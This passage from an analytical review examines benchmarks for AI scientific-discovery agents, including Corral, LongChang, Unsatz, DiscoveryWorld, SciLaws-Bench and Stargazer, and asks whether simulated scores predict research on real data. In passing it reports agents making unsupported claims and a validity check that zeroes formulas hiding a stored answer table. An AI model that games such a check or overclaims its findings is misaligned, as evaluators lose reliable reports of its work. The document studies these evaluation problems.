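Another approach is to read what agents write as they work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, using a set of test environments called Corral. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a hidden electrical circuit.

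Ríos-García and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label each step in the written record of a run as a hypothesis, evidence, a test, a judgement, a change of belief or a commitment to a conclusion, and mark which steps depended on which others. They then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
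| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% figure counts every record in which the agent neglected at least one result, so it doesn't measure the share of evidence that agents ignored. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mainly required following a procedure, where many results may need no response. It was 60% in tasks that required hypotheses. The 26% figure doesn't measure how often agents gave up refuted beliefs, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The labels may also contain errors, and one of the three models under study assigned them.

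Ríos-García and colleagues also asked whether the problem lay in the model or in the scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools. In their statistical analysis, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice between two common scaffolds accounted for 1.5%. They also gave agents part of the record of a successful run. In the domains that depended most on hypotheses, this helped only when the record included all but the last one or two steps. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the faults.

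The study appeared in April 2026 and used three models that were already old: GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Later work has found similar faults in newer models, though usually at rates that cannot be compared directly.

The closest comparison is in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined 243 attempts at NewtonBench by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. The model made a claim that its own data did not support in 25.1% of attempts. In 15.7%, it recognised evidence against a hypothesis but did not revise the hypothesis. Yu and colleagues then added a scaffold that lists every hypothesis, records which results support or contradict it, and shows the model the full list before it submits an answer. The two rates fell to 19.8% and 9.5%, and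 accuracy on the benchmark rose from 46.6% to 60.9%.

This counts against the conclusion that scaffolds can do little, although most of the unsupported claims remained even with the scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two general-purpose scaffolds, neither designed to make an agent reconsider its beliefs.

Yu and colleagues' results also show how much a score can depend on the benchmark. In both NewtonBench and a set of simulated chemical reactions, the agent has to find a hidden law by experiment. With a standard scaffold, the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.7% on NewtonBench, below Flash-Lite, but 87.7% on the chemical reactions, where Flash-Lite scored 64.2%.

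Other studies from late 2026 describe this failure to revise in more detail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which covers general tasks rather than science, examined runs that went wrong. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the mistake's effects appeared. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.7 similarly dismissed evidence of invisible particles as noise and chaotic motion. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that agents sometimes interpreted new evidence to fit their first hypothesis, and that only about 22% of their exploratory steps were strategic.

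Models with higher scores are not necessarily better at catching errors. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on scientific tasks with errors planted at different stages. Models that did better on the tasks without planted errors sometimes had larger drops in performance when errors were present, and agents often continued without detecting them.

Some studies find that agents cling to their first ideas, but *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models reacted too strongly to new data when searching for the best candidate among many combinations. Their beliefs moved most after the first results. Language models may therefore give evidence too much weight in one kind of task and too little in another, and a benchmark with only one kind would miss one of these errors.

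### What written reasoning can show

Studies of written records assume that what a model writes reflects how it reached its answer, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated during strategic games with beliefs inferred from their internal activity, and found that the inferred beliefs could be substantially more accurate. A model might therefore use a result that it never mentions, and the Corral analysis would count that result as ignored. In the biochemical study, by contrast, models' stated beliefs agreed well with their choices.

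Tests of behaviour do not depend on whether an agent's written reasoning is faithful. Zhang and Li's measure needs only the agent's answers and its report on whether the data were adequate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to rival hypotheses after each experiment with those that the rules of probability would give for the same evidence. It also checks whether an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments would have become more confident in the true hypothesis.

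A further objection is that good results may not need textbook method. Balmer found the formula for hydrogen's spectrum without a theory or a series of planned tests. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the knowledge their agents produced "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". But later tests can justify a law however someone arrived at it, so an agent that guesses a law after two experiments has still found it if the law goes on to predict new results.

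A model can score well on a single attempt by luck. *From Prompts to Posteriors* points out that a model may beat the ideal reasoner if it puts all its confidence in one hypothesis after one experiment and happens to be right. It is unlikely to be lucky in many different worlds, so a high pass rate across unpublished worlds is good evidence that a model learns from data, even if its written records look careless.

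Method matters more in a laboratory than on a benchmark, because no scoring program there can check the answer, and the agent's own checks may be the only way to catch a wrong law before anyone bases months of work on it. Two agents with the same pass rate could therefore differ greatly in value to a scientist if one usually notices when its law has failed and the other submits it anyway.

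## What simulated worlds leave out, and how designers have responded

A law-discovery task gives the agent a question, working instruments and good reason to expect a short answer. Premise 3 is that the remaining work still draws on enough of the ability to make discoveries. In response to doubts about this, some designers have built simulators from real data or set agents open research problems. Many others have kept constructed tasks but restored some of what the simpler ones omit. Each remedy makes the test more expensive, the grading less certain, or the cause of a failure harder to identify.

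### Choosing a question

LongChang, the set of simulated rooms described in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, asks the agent to explore freely and report what it learns, with no set research task. The agent can push, throw and hold balls and boxes, and it can design apparatus, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. Fourteen of the 15 scenes have one altered law each, and the other follows ordinary physics. In one altered scene, a force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds.

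GPT-6 Astra found that law because, while holding a blue ball, it saw the red ball start to move. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay, and checked whether pushing the blue ball would reset it. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

A report counts as a discovery if it states the altered law correctly, including the objects and conditions involved, and if the recorded experiments support all of its claims. Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of runs, and the eleven other models made none. The table shows Astra's results under different conditions. The published percentages correspond to three runs in each of the 14 altered scenes.

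| Condition | Runs with a discovery, of 42 |
|---|---|
| Free exploration | 7 (16.7%) |
| With a task and a clue about the scene | 12 (28.6%) |
| Without the option to build apparatus | 2 (4.8%) |
| Separate comparison: limit of 100 turns | 7 (16.7%) |
| Separate comparison: limit of 500 turns | 6 (14.3%) |

A longer limit did not help, because Astra stopped after about 40 turns either way. The task and clue seem to have helped, as does the option to build apparatus, but the samples are small. If these conditions made no difference, gaps at least this large would still appear about 30% of the time for the task and clue and 16% of the time for the apparatus. Even with a task and a clue, Astra failed in 30 of 42 runs, so most of its difficulty lay in working out the law rather than finding a question to ask.

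The zeros for the other models are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 stated the altered law correctly in 7 runs, only one fewer than Astra, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. Opus may have overclaimed in every report, but some of the gap could also come from a judge that was too strict or biased. The judge was another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and no person checked its verdicts. OpenAI developed both Sol and Astra, and the two OpenAI models tested had the highest pass rates on evidence, at 98% and 38%.

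Removing the task creates this uncertainty because an agent free to investigate anything can make many kinds of claim, and no simple program can check them all. Removing the task also makes false discoveries a problem. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming an anomaly that did not exist or for explaining ordinary events without enough evidence.

LongChang also restores only part of the task of choosing a question. Each altered scene contains one planted anomaly, and the agent scores only by finding it. The agent has to notice the anomaly and investigate it, but it never has to judge which of several real questions would be worth a year of work.

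### Deciding what the law contains

An agent that has found its own question may still receive a list of the quantities that matter. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) removes much of this help. Physicists use "ansatz" for the form they assume a law has before they fit it to data. In *Unsatz*, the agent has to work out this form, including any quantities that no instrument measures.

In one simulated world, the agent can measure two populations that compete only through hidden resources, each feeding on a resource that the other uses up. The agent has 243 units to spend on experiments, such as holding one population fixed to see how the other responds. It then writes its proposed law as a short program, and a fitting routine estimates the constants. The law must predict what happens outside the agent's normal range of conditions, under new interventions, and over much longer periods.

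GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models solved between 17 and 24.

Ji and colleagues know the true law of each world, so they could test why agents failed. In 268 of 490 failed investigations, the agent had enough data but missed the form of the law, since the true form would have passed if fitted to the same data. Ji and colleagues also refitted other agents' failed laws to the data Astra had collected in worlds it solved, and only 11 of 197 passed. In Causal Discovery Bench, by contrast, most errors began with the choice of experiments, so the hardest part of discovery seems to depend on the task.

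Unsatz grades only predictions. Of the 230 laws that passed, 224 had different terms from the true law, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. A pass is good evidence that a law works in unfamiliar conditions, but it does not show that the agent found the true law's structure. The agent also still has some help, since it knows which experiments are available and receives a language in which the true law can always be written.

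### Carrying out a whole study

Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024) built *DiscoveryWorld*, a simulated world in which an agent carries out a complete study, from forming a hypothesis to acting on the result. They chose simulation because real experiments are expensive and tend to focus attention on the details of one field. DiscoveryWorld has eight themes, such as dating ancient objects and finding out why colonists on another planet keep falling ill. Each theme has three levels of difficulty, with five variants at each level, making 120 tasks. The agent walks around a grid, picks things up, uses instruments and sometimes talks to other characters.

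In one theme, the agent has to start a reactor by tuning it to the resonance frequency of a crystal. It must discover which measurable property of crystals determines their frequency, work out the formula, and use it to set the reactor. The task has three scores:

- Completion records whether the reactor starts.
- Procedure gives credit for useful steps, such as examining each crystal with the right instrument.
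- Knowledge records whether the agent's notes or report state the finding. In one variant, the finding is that the frequency equals 96 times the density reading plus 102.

Separate scores are useful because someone can complete a task without understanding it. Jansen and colleagues recruited 11 scientists with master's degrees or doctorates to try 16 of the harder tasks. Some who got stuck used brute force, such as trying every possible frequency, which could start the reactor without revealing the rule.

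The next table compares the scientists with two GPT-4o agents, ReAct and Hypothesizer. ReAct writes down a thought before each action, and Hypothesizer also keeps a running list of hypotheses and measurements.

| | Completion, normal level | Knowledge, normal level | Completion, hardest level | Knowledge, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 76% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| ReAct | 18% | 14% | 18% | 10% |
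| Hypothesizer | 23% | 19% | 8% | 8% |

At least one scientist completed each of the 16 tasks, so none was impossible. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the gap may be much smaller now. RSI-Bench's *Improve a Scientific Discovery Agent* describes a later exercise in which AI agents rewrote the software around a fixed, unnamed model to improve its results on two of the hardest themes. The best of three attempts scored 0.21 on hidden worlds, where the scientists' average would be about 0.57. The comparison is unfair to the model because it had only 240 actions per world, while the scientists had averaged 470 on the illness theme, not counting walking.

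Jansen and colleagues kept the science in DiscoveryWorld realistic so that agents could use common sense. An agent's score therefore reflects both what it already knew and what it found out, though the variants change the specific answers. NewtonBench instead departs from realistic science to prevent recall.

In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) objects that DiscoveryWorld's tools and physics are much simpler than those of real research. Cui instead converted 30 neuroscience papers into networks of questions, studies and results. The agent proposes a question, designs a study, reads a result and decides what to do next. Some results are plausible fakes, included to test whether the agent will ask to repeat the study. When shown the fakes in isolation, models recognised them only about half the time, and they could do even worse during a long investigation.

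InquiTree has more realistic content than DiscoveryWorld, but its agents never carry out a study. They also have to follow the same steps as the original scientists. A program compares each proposal with the questions and studies in the scientists' paper, and an agent that repeatedly fails to match them gets a hint naming the expected step. An agent gets no credit for proposing a sensible study that the original scientists did not think of.

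Longer tasks also cost more to run. Agents in *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) carry out research campaigns over several rounds. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72% of its trials for a total of $190, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 28% for $7. Each agent had only 18 trials, so the 95% interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 47% to 90%. A designer with a fixed budget has to choose between longer tasks and a more precise score.

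### Covering more kinds of research

A suite of tests can cover more parts of research than any single task can. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) combines eleven benchmarks in four categories.

| Category | Benchmarks | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and understanding literature | 5 | 617 |
| Writing and running code | 3 | 982 |
| Analysing data | 1 | 239 |
| Complete research projects | 2 | 80 |

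The tests cover a broad range of activities but a narrower range of fields. About 73% of the test problems come from computer science, and all the experiments in the complete projects are software. Grading is also least certain for the tasks most like research. A language model judges the data analysis and the complete projects, while a program scores all three coding benchmarks.

The best of the 57 agents scored 53% overall. On the complete projects, agents finished up to about 70% of the steps, but the best finished every step in only 5% of projects. Bragg and colleagues explain that an agent with an independent 70% chance of completing each step of a ten-step project will complete all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

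These were 2025 models, and newer ones should do better, but failures still compound across steps, which affects how scores should be read. An agent that completes 95% of steps would finish about 60% of ten-step projects. If agents improved from 70% to 95% on separate tests of each step, they could finish about twenty times as many projects. Someone who saw only the step scores would overestimate the earlier agent and underestimate the progress since.

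*ResearchClawBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published results, using 40 tasks across ten scientific fields. Different models led in different fields, but each field has only four tasks on average, so many of those leads could be due to chance. Tasks that were hard for one agent were usually hard for the others too.

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a system that uses AI agents to turn machine-learning papers into a much larger set of tasks. The agents reproduce a paper's method, write a problem statement, set the rules and check the finished task. The first release contains 1,000 tasks. Building them took 2,286 hours of GPU computing and 51 billion input tokens (pieces of text).

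Lu and colleagues tested agents in two modes. In improve mode, the agent receives the paper's method and tries to improve it. In innovate mode, it receives only the problem. Agents beat the reproduced method in 84% of improve attempts and 74% of innovate attempts.

This is weaker than beating the original researchers at their own work. The builders often shrank the experiments to save computing time, and the researchers had not designed their methods for the smaller versions. A later agent can also tune its method to the exact task. No person reviewed the papers or the tasks, so errors that the building agents shared could have survived the checks.

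Models' rankings in the two modes were only loosely related, and Lu and colleagues conclude that improving and innovating are "related but distinct research abilities". If so, a test of one would be a poor substitute for a test of the other, which would count against premise 2 as well as premise 3. But the rankings come from only ten tasks, chosen because they were cheap to run, and with so few, chance alone would make two rankings disagree somewhat even if both modes measured the same ability. Splitting the tasks in half would help check this, by showing whether rankings from the two halves agree better within a mode than across modes. The top results also suggest that the abilities overlap somewhat, since Claude Fable 5 came first at improving and was in the top two at innovating.

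The thousand tasks all come from machine learning, where an experiment is a program and a computer can measure the outcome. Lu and colleagues also left out papers whose main contribution was a theory, a dataset or a single finding. Automation has made it easy to add more tasks of this kind, but it has not added research that needs a laboratory.

### Stating what a test leaves out

A designer can also leave the gaps in place and tell readers about them. ARIA, a British research funding agency, took this approach with Albert, an agent that splits its work into roles such as proposing theories and choosing which to test. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, and Albert has up to 24 hours to find them using simulated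 instruments.

ARIA states that its simulated worlds are not real laboratories. The results show how an agent searches for hidden rules in controlled conditions, but not whether it could complete a real discovery from start to finish.

Results varied by field. Albert found all five chemistry rules with GPT-5.5 as its model, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every rule with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. In each of the other three worlds, it found at most three of the five rules with either model. Each figure is the best of three runs in a single world, so it doesn't show how reliably Albert would repeat that result.

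Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, give a longer account of the same work and disclose a weakness in the scoring. An agent that finds three rules and invents two false ones can score the same as one that finds three and claims nothing more. They call the score "not a full measure of scientific quality". LongChang's rule is nearly the opposite, since a report that makes unsupported claims can lose all credit for a correct law. If LongChang gave credit for correct laws alone, as ARIA does, Claude Opus 5 would be almost level with GPT-6 Astra.

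ARIA also had Albert mix 40 simulated compounds to make the best material it could. The agent lost points for each experiment after the first 15. When Albert could write its own code, it made the best materials on average with Gemini 3.1, but ran about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 with GPT-5.4. Which model did better depends on the size of the penalty for each extra experiment. The designer of a simulation has to make up that penalty, whereas the cost of an experiment in a real laboratory comes from wages and materials.

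ARIA keeps the hidden rules secret so that future models cannot learn them in training and recall them during the test. But this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the experiments are enough to identify every rule. An outside check of this kind exposed the faulty rubrics in DiscoverPhysics.

### Whether the omissions are fatal

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the missing parts are essential. They accept that AI agents are useful assistants but think larger models and better scaffolds will not be enough to make them independent scientists.

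Bisht and colleagues' main example is the search for a solid material that can carry ions in a battery. Before the search starts, someone has to decide whether the field most needs better conductivity, greater stability or a material that factories can make. A benchmark with an automatic score begins after someone has made this choice. Bisht and colleagues fear that AI draws researchers towards whatever is easy to measure, which they call the McNamara fallacy.

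The laboratory work then depends on knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which recipes tend to fail and which readings come from the shape of the sample rather than the material. Someone also has to interpret the result, which may change the theory that prompted the experiment. Bisht and colleagues argue that the knowledge connecting these steps becomes visible only when researchers move from one step to the next. If they are right, even a suite that tested every step separately would miss this important knowledge.

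They also argue that models tend to have similar ideas. They asked 12 models for new hypotheses based on published papers. For papers on materials, taking ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of all ten from one model only raised the effective number of distinct ideas from 2.9 to 3.6. The test compared models only with one another, so it does not show whether ten scientists would have produced more variety.

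Some of their other evidence is less damaging to AI than it looks. They cite a 2016 study in which a program trained on unpublished failed experiments chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. The study shows that records of failure are valuable, but also that a program can learn from them once someone supplies them. Their complaint that most scientific benchmarks test a single prediction does not apply to law-discovery tasks, which run over many rounds. They also recommend simulators for training AI scientists, so their argument counts only against treating a simulator score as proof of independence.

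Defenders of simulated worlds can reply that scientists also leave things out of their experiments on purpose, to isolate the cause of a result. Ji and colleagues fixed the language and the fitting routine in Unsatz for this reason, which let them show that many agents had enough data but missed the form of the law. Researchers can't make the same check on an open question, because nobody knows the true law.

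On this view, an omission is a problem only when someone uses the score to support a claim about research as a whole. An eye test leaves out nearly everything a pilot does, but failing it can still show that someone should not fly. A low law-discovery score can be informative in the same way, but only about research that depends on finding laws.

The reply works for a claim about one skill. Whether it works for claim (a), that a high scorer is good at research, depends largely on how the missing parts of research combine with the tested one. Suppose that a discovery requires an agent to notice a good question and then find the law that answers it, and that success at one is independent of success at the other. The figures below are invented.

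| | Good questions noticed | Laws found | Discoveries made alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Agent B | 50% | 40% | 20% |

A law-discovery benchmark would rank A first, but B would make more discoveries on its own. If a scientist supplied the questions, A would be the better choice. If both agents noticed questions equally often, the benchmark would rank them correctly whether or not a scientist supplied the questions, but it would still overstate how much each could do alone.

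The same reasoning limits claim (b), that rising scores show rising research ability. If A's successors learned to find every law but noticed no more questions than A does, their benchmark score would rise from 60% to 100%, but the discoveries they made alone could rise only from 12% to 20%.

There is some evidence that leading agents differ in ways that one kind of score would miss. GPT-6 Astra solved more worlds than Claude Fable 5.1 in Unsatz, which grades predictions. *EurekaBench* (2026) gives agents an anomaly to explain and grades predictions and scientific insight separately. The two agents tied on predictions at 47.4%, close to the 48.8% for solutions by human scientists. On insight, Fable scored 42.4% and Astra 29.4%, compared with 69.7% for the scientists. The agents ran in different software, which may account for part of their gap in insight.

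## Whether models that do well in simulation do well on real data

Premise 4 is that agents that do better in simulated worlds also do better on similar problems with real data. Checking this requires running the same models on the simulated and real-data versions of the same problems. Researchers rarely do this, because most science benchmarks give agents a fixed dataset, and *Autonomous Science Bench* points out that those that let agents choose experiments largely rely on simulation. The most direct comparison comes from SciLaws-Bench, which Huang and colleagues built in 2026. It has 118 problems from six disciplines, each with a real dataset and a simulator based on it.

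### One problem in two versions

Each problem asks for a formula that predicts one quantity from others, such as how much carbon dioxide a porous material takes up at a given pressure. Huang and colleagues collected 291 formulas that researchers had published for these problems and measured how well each one predicts the data.

In the real version, the agent receives part of the data and looks for a formula that predicts the rest. For example, it might see how 11 crystals bend light of different colours, and then face a test on three other crystals. The first score is for predictive fit. On problems that measure the size of the prediction error, it is

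1 − ½ × (error of the agent's formula / error of the best published formula),

with a minimum of 0. An agent that matches the best published formula scores 0.5, one that halves its error scores 0.75, and one that doubles its error scores 0.

The real version also has a score for scientific validity. A language model checks the formula against requirements from the literature, for instance that a quantity never becomes negative, and a formula that hides a table of stored answers scores zero. This score can differ sharply from the score for fit. On a problem about how gold nuclei capture neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit of any model, but its formula included a second peak that the data do not contain. The formula met two of the five requirements but scored zero for validity because it failed the check for hidden answers.

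To make the simulated version, Huang and colleagues had AI agents propose changes to the structure of a published formula. In an earthquake problem, the change was an extra term for the energy that rock absorbs as the shaking travels. The researchers then fitted the altered formula's constants to the real data so that the simulator produces realistic values. The agent being tested starts with no data and has up to ten rounds of experiments, in which it can measure roughly as many points as the real version supplies, or more.

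The score in the simulated version is for structural recovery. A language model compares the agent's formula with the hidden law and gives one of five grades:

- 0 for an invalid or unrelated formula
- 0.25 for the relevant variables or the general trend
- 0.5 for the published formula without the changes
- 0.75 for the published formula with most of the added terms
- 1 for the complete hidden law

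Five experts graded 135 of the same answers. The model's grade matched their consensus exactly on two thirds of these answers and was within one step of it on 98.5%. The experts agreed with one another about as well.

Even the simulator's noise comes from real measurements. Huang and colleagues took the differences between the fitted law and the real data, removed any systematic pattern, and drew random errors from what was left. Where the errors were large, they shrank them until the law explained about 90% of the variation. Removing the pattern keeps the task fair, because otherwise the simulator would not follow its own hidden law. But scientists often learn that a law is incomplete from a systematic pattern in its errors, so the simulator leaves out an important feature of real data.

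### What the models already knew

The memory audit covered all 118 formulas, including the 11 that every model could reproduce. Each of the 14 models saw the names, units and typical ranges of the variables, but no data, and tried five times to write down the standard formula. Huang and colleagues counted a formula as remembered if at least three of the five attempts had the same form as the best published one. Models remembered 32% of the formulas on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 remembered the most, at 44%. There were 46 formulas that no model remembered. The table compares results for the best-known and least-known formulas, averaged over the models.

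| Result | 11 formulas that every model remembered | 46 formulas that no model remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Real data: beat the best published formula | 12% | 36% |
| Real data: about equal to it | 49% | 16% |
| Simulator: found at least the published formula | 92% | 61% |
| Simulator: found the complete hidden law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

Memory seems to help little in finding the complete hidden law, so the alterations worked as intended. But it does help with the first half of the marks. An agent that submitted the published formula without learning anything new would score about 0.5 in both versions, so the two scores could agree across models for a reason unrelated to discovery.

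The first row could mean that remembering a formula stops agents from looking for a better one. Alternatively, famous formulas may be harder to beat because they became famous for working well.

### Two very different correlations

Models that did better in the simulator generally did better on the real data. Across the 14 models, average scores for structural recovery and predictive fit have a correlation of 0.83. GPT-6 came first on both and GPT-4o-mini came last on both. In 77 of the 91 pairs of models, the same model was ahead on both scores. The correlation is still 0.83 without GPT-4o-mini, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval for all 14 models runs from 0.53 to 0.94.

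Huang and colleagues also compared whether GPT-6 found the hidden law in the simulated version of each problem with how well it predicted the real data for the same problem. Across the 118 problems, the correlation between the two scores was 0.06, which is close to zero.

The invented scores below show how both results can be true.

| Model and version (invented scores) | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Average |
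|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, simulated | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Model A, real | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Model B, simulated | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Model B, real | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Model C, simulated | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Model C, real | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

Each model scores ten points more than the one before it on every problem in both versions, so the averages rise together and the correlation across models is 1. But the easy problems are 1 and 3 in the simulator and 1 and 2 with real data, so the correlation across problems within any one model is 0.

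The correlation across models is relevant to claim (a), that a model with a high score is good at research. Someone could use the simulated scores to choose correctly between A, B and C for work on real data. The correlation is also relevant to claim (b), about rising scores, if the models come from different generations.

The correlation across problems indicates whether success on a simulated problem predicts success on its real counterpart. A chemist who saw GPT-6 solve the simulated version of a problem would have little reason to expect it to do well on the real one.

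Neither figure tests claim (c), that training gains carry over, because nobody trained a model between the two measurements. The low figure is still a reason for caution. Training in simulators rewards a model for overcoming whatever makes simulated problems hard. The problems GPT-6 found hard in the simulator were not especially hard for it with real data.

### Why the figure of 0.06 is so low

Chance cannot explain the weak correlation, because with 118 problems its 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.24. Unreliable scores would lower the correlation, but even if half the variation in each score were random, the underlying correlation would be only about 0.12.

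A better explanation is that the two versions measure different things. On the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since 1958, GPT-5.5 described the real data with a cubic trend and a repeating yearly cycle. It scored 0.78, well above the best published formula. In the simulator, the hidden law was exponential growth. GPT-5.5 tried an exponential, then submitted a quadratic that fitted the data but had the wrong form, and scored 0.25. It found a flexible curve that fitted well in both versions, but only the real version rewards that. The gap between the scores is therefore weak evidence about whether models that do well in simulation do well on real data.

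Scores on the real version also depend on the quality of earlier research, because an agent easily scores high when the best published formula is poor but struggles when that formula is nearly perfect. On the problem about crystals and light, GPT-5.5 found the complete hidden law in the simulator but scored 0.21 on the real data, well below the best published formula.

Another difference is that an agent with fixed data cannot collect more. In one problem, about how electric charge is distributed inside a proton, the agent receives 37 measurements at energies up to 1.83 units and is tested on energies from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried six kinds of formula that fitted the measurements about equally well, but their predictions at the far end of the test range ran from 0.09 to 1.02. In the simulator, it could have taken a measurement there and ruled most of them out. Eight of the 14 models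 scored zero for fit on this problem, and seven of those eight had full marks for validity.

With real data, an agent needs good judgement about which of its formulas to trust. Huang and colleagues recovered the formulas that models tried while working on 66 of the real problems. GPT-5.4-mini's best formula would have scored 0.14 more, on average, than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04.

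Even on real data alone, fit was only weakly related to scientific quality. For each real problem, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models with different fit scores. The model with the better fit also had the higher validity score in 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no relationship. The correlation between fit on real data and structure in a simulator might therefore be low even if the simulators were perfect copies of reality. Scoring predictive fit on both the real and simulated versions would remove this ambiguity, but Huang and colleagues did not calculate it for the simulators.

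The difference in scoring also makes progress between generations hard to compare. GPT-6 beat GPT-5.5 by 14.2 points in the simulators (95% interval 8.9 to 19.7). On real data, it led by 1.2 points in predictive fit (interval −1.5 to 4.0). Someone who relied on claim (b) and saw only the simulated scores would have expected a clear improvement on real data, and there may have been almost none. But real measurements contain noise that no formula can predict, so a model that already matches the best published formulas may have little room to improve.

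### Planets around real stars

The astronomy benchmark *Stargazer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of different scores by using the same tests for synthetic and real data. It gave eight models 100 synthetic and 20 real problems about finding planets. A planet's gravity makes its star move slightly back and forth, and astronomers can measure the star's velocity. The agent receives a list of times and velocities, the uncertainty of each measurement, and the star's mass. It has to work out how many planets there are and describe their orbits.

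An answer passes only if it meets four conditions. The two statistical conditions are that the predicted velocities are close to the measured ones and that the proposed planets explain the data better than a constant velocity would, after a penalty for complexity. The two physical conditions are that the number of planets is right and that their orbits closely match the true ones. The agent can submit several answers and learns which conditions each one failed.

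| Problems | Best pass rate of any model |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, easy (20) | 80% |
| Synthetic, medium (40) | 35% |
| Synthetic, hard (40) | 6% |
| Real data (20) | 0% |

No model passed any of the 20 real problems in three runs. A model with a true pass rate of 30% would fail all 20 less than once in a thousand tries, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Every answer the models submitted for real stars fitted the data better than a constant velocity did, and 40% fitted it closely, but none had the right orbits. The closest answers had the right orbital periods but overestimated how fast the star moves.

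Some of the real problems are very hard. Fourteen of the 20 have more than one planet in the official answer, and some of the signals are weaker than one metre per second. The data for the star 51 Pegasi come from six instruments, each with its own zero point. But others look easy. For example, the star HD 179949 has one known planet, which changes the star's velocity by more than 100 metres per second.

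When every agent fails on problems like that one, the test may be at fault. Liu and colleagues refitted the real data with standard astronomy software and obtained the published orbits, so the data do support the answers. They also ran two conventional programs, with no language model, on the synthetic problems, and each solved 95% of the easy ones. But they give no results for these programs on the real stars. If the programs had succeeded there, that would have clearly shown that the agents were at fault.

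Some of the official answers are also less certain than the answers to synthetic problems. Two of the 20 problems appear to use the same 190 observations of the star HD 10180. The official answer is five planets for one and seven for the other, so an agent that gave the same answer to both could pass at most one.

The results are a reason not to take a score at face value, since a pass rate of 80% on easy synthetic problems came with no success on real ones. They cannot show whether models that do better in simulation also do better on real data, because all eight scored zero on the real problems. They are also dated, since the models include OpenAI's o3-mini and the newest are from early 2026.

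However, one of the faults has lasted. On the hard synthetic problems, the models usually met the statistical conditions by fitting curves well, but they often failed to find the right planets and met the physical conditions less than 40% of the time. *EurekaBench* reports something similar in newer agents, which tended to treat the search for a mechanism as numerical optimisation.

### The general factor

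SciLaws-Bench is therefore the main evidence that models keep their ranking from simulation to real data. Its correlation of 0.83 is only slightly higher than those often found between scores on very different AI benchmarks.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied the scores of open models on 19 language and reasoning tasks, such as understanding sports and tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Kearns used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden dimensions that could produce the correlations among many tests. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. Models' positions on this factor were related to their size (number of weights). After Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

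A general factor of this kind is a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models. It need not correspond to any one mechanism inside them, since more training of every kind would also produce such a factor by making larger and newer models better at most things.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found the same pattern in leading models. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations from a public leaderboard from July 2026, each with scores on all twelve benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, coding, following instructions and simulated office work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first factor explained 74.5% of the shared variance. Companies rarely publish the size of these models, so Zhu used release dates instead, which explained about half of the variation in the factor.

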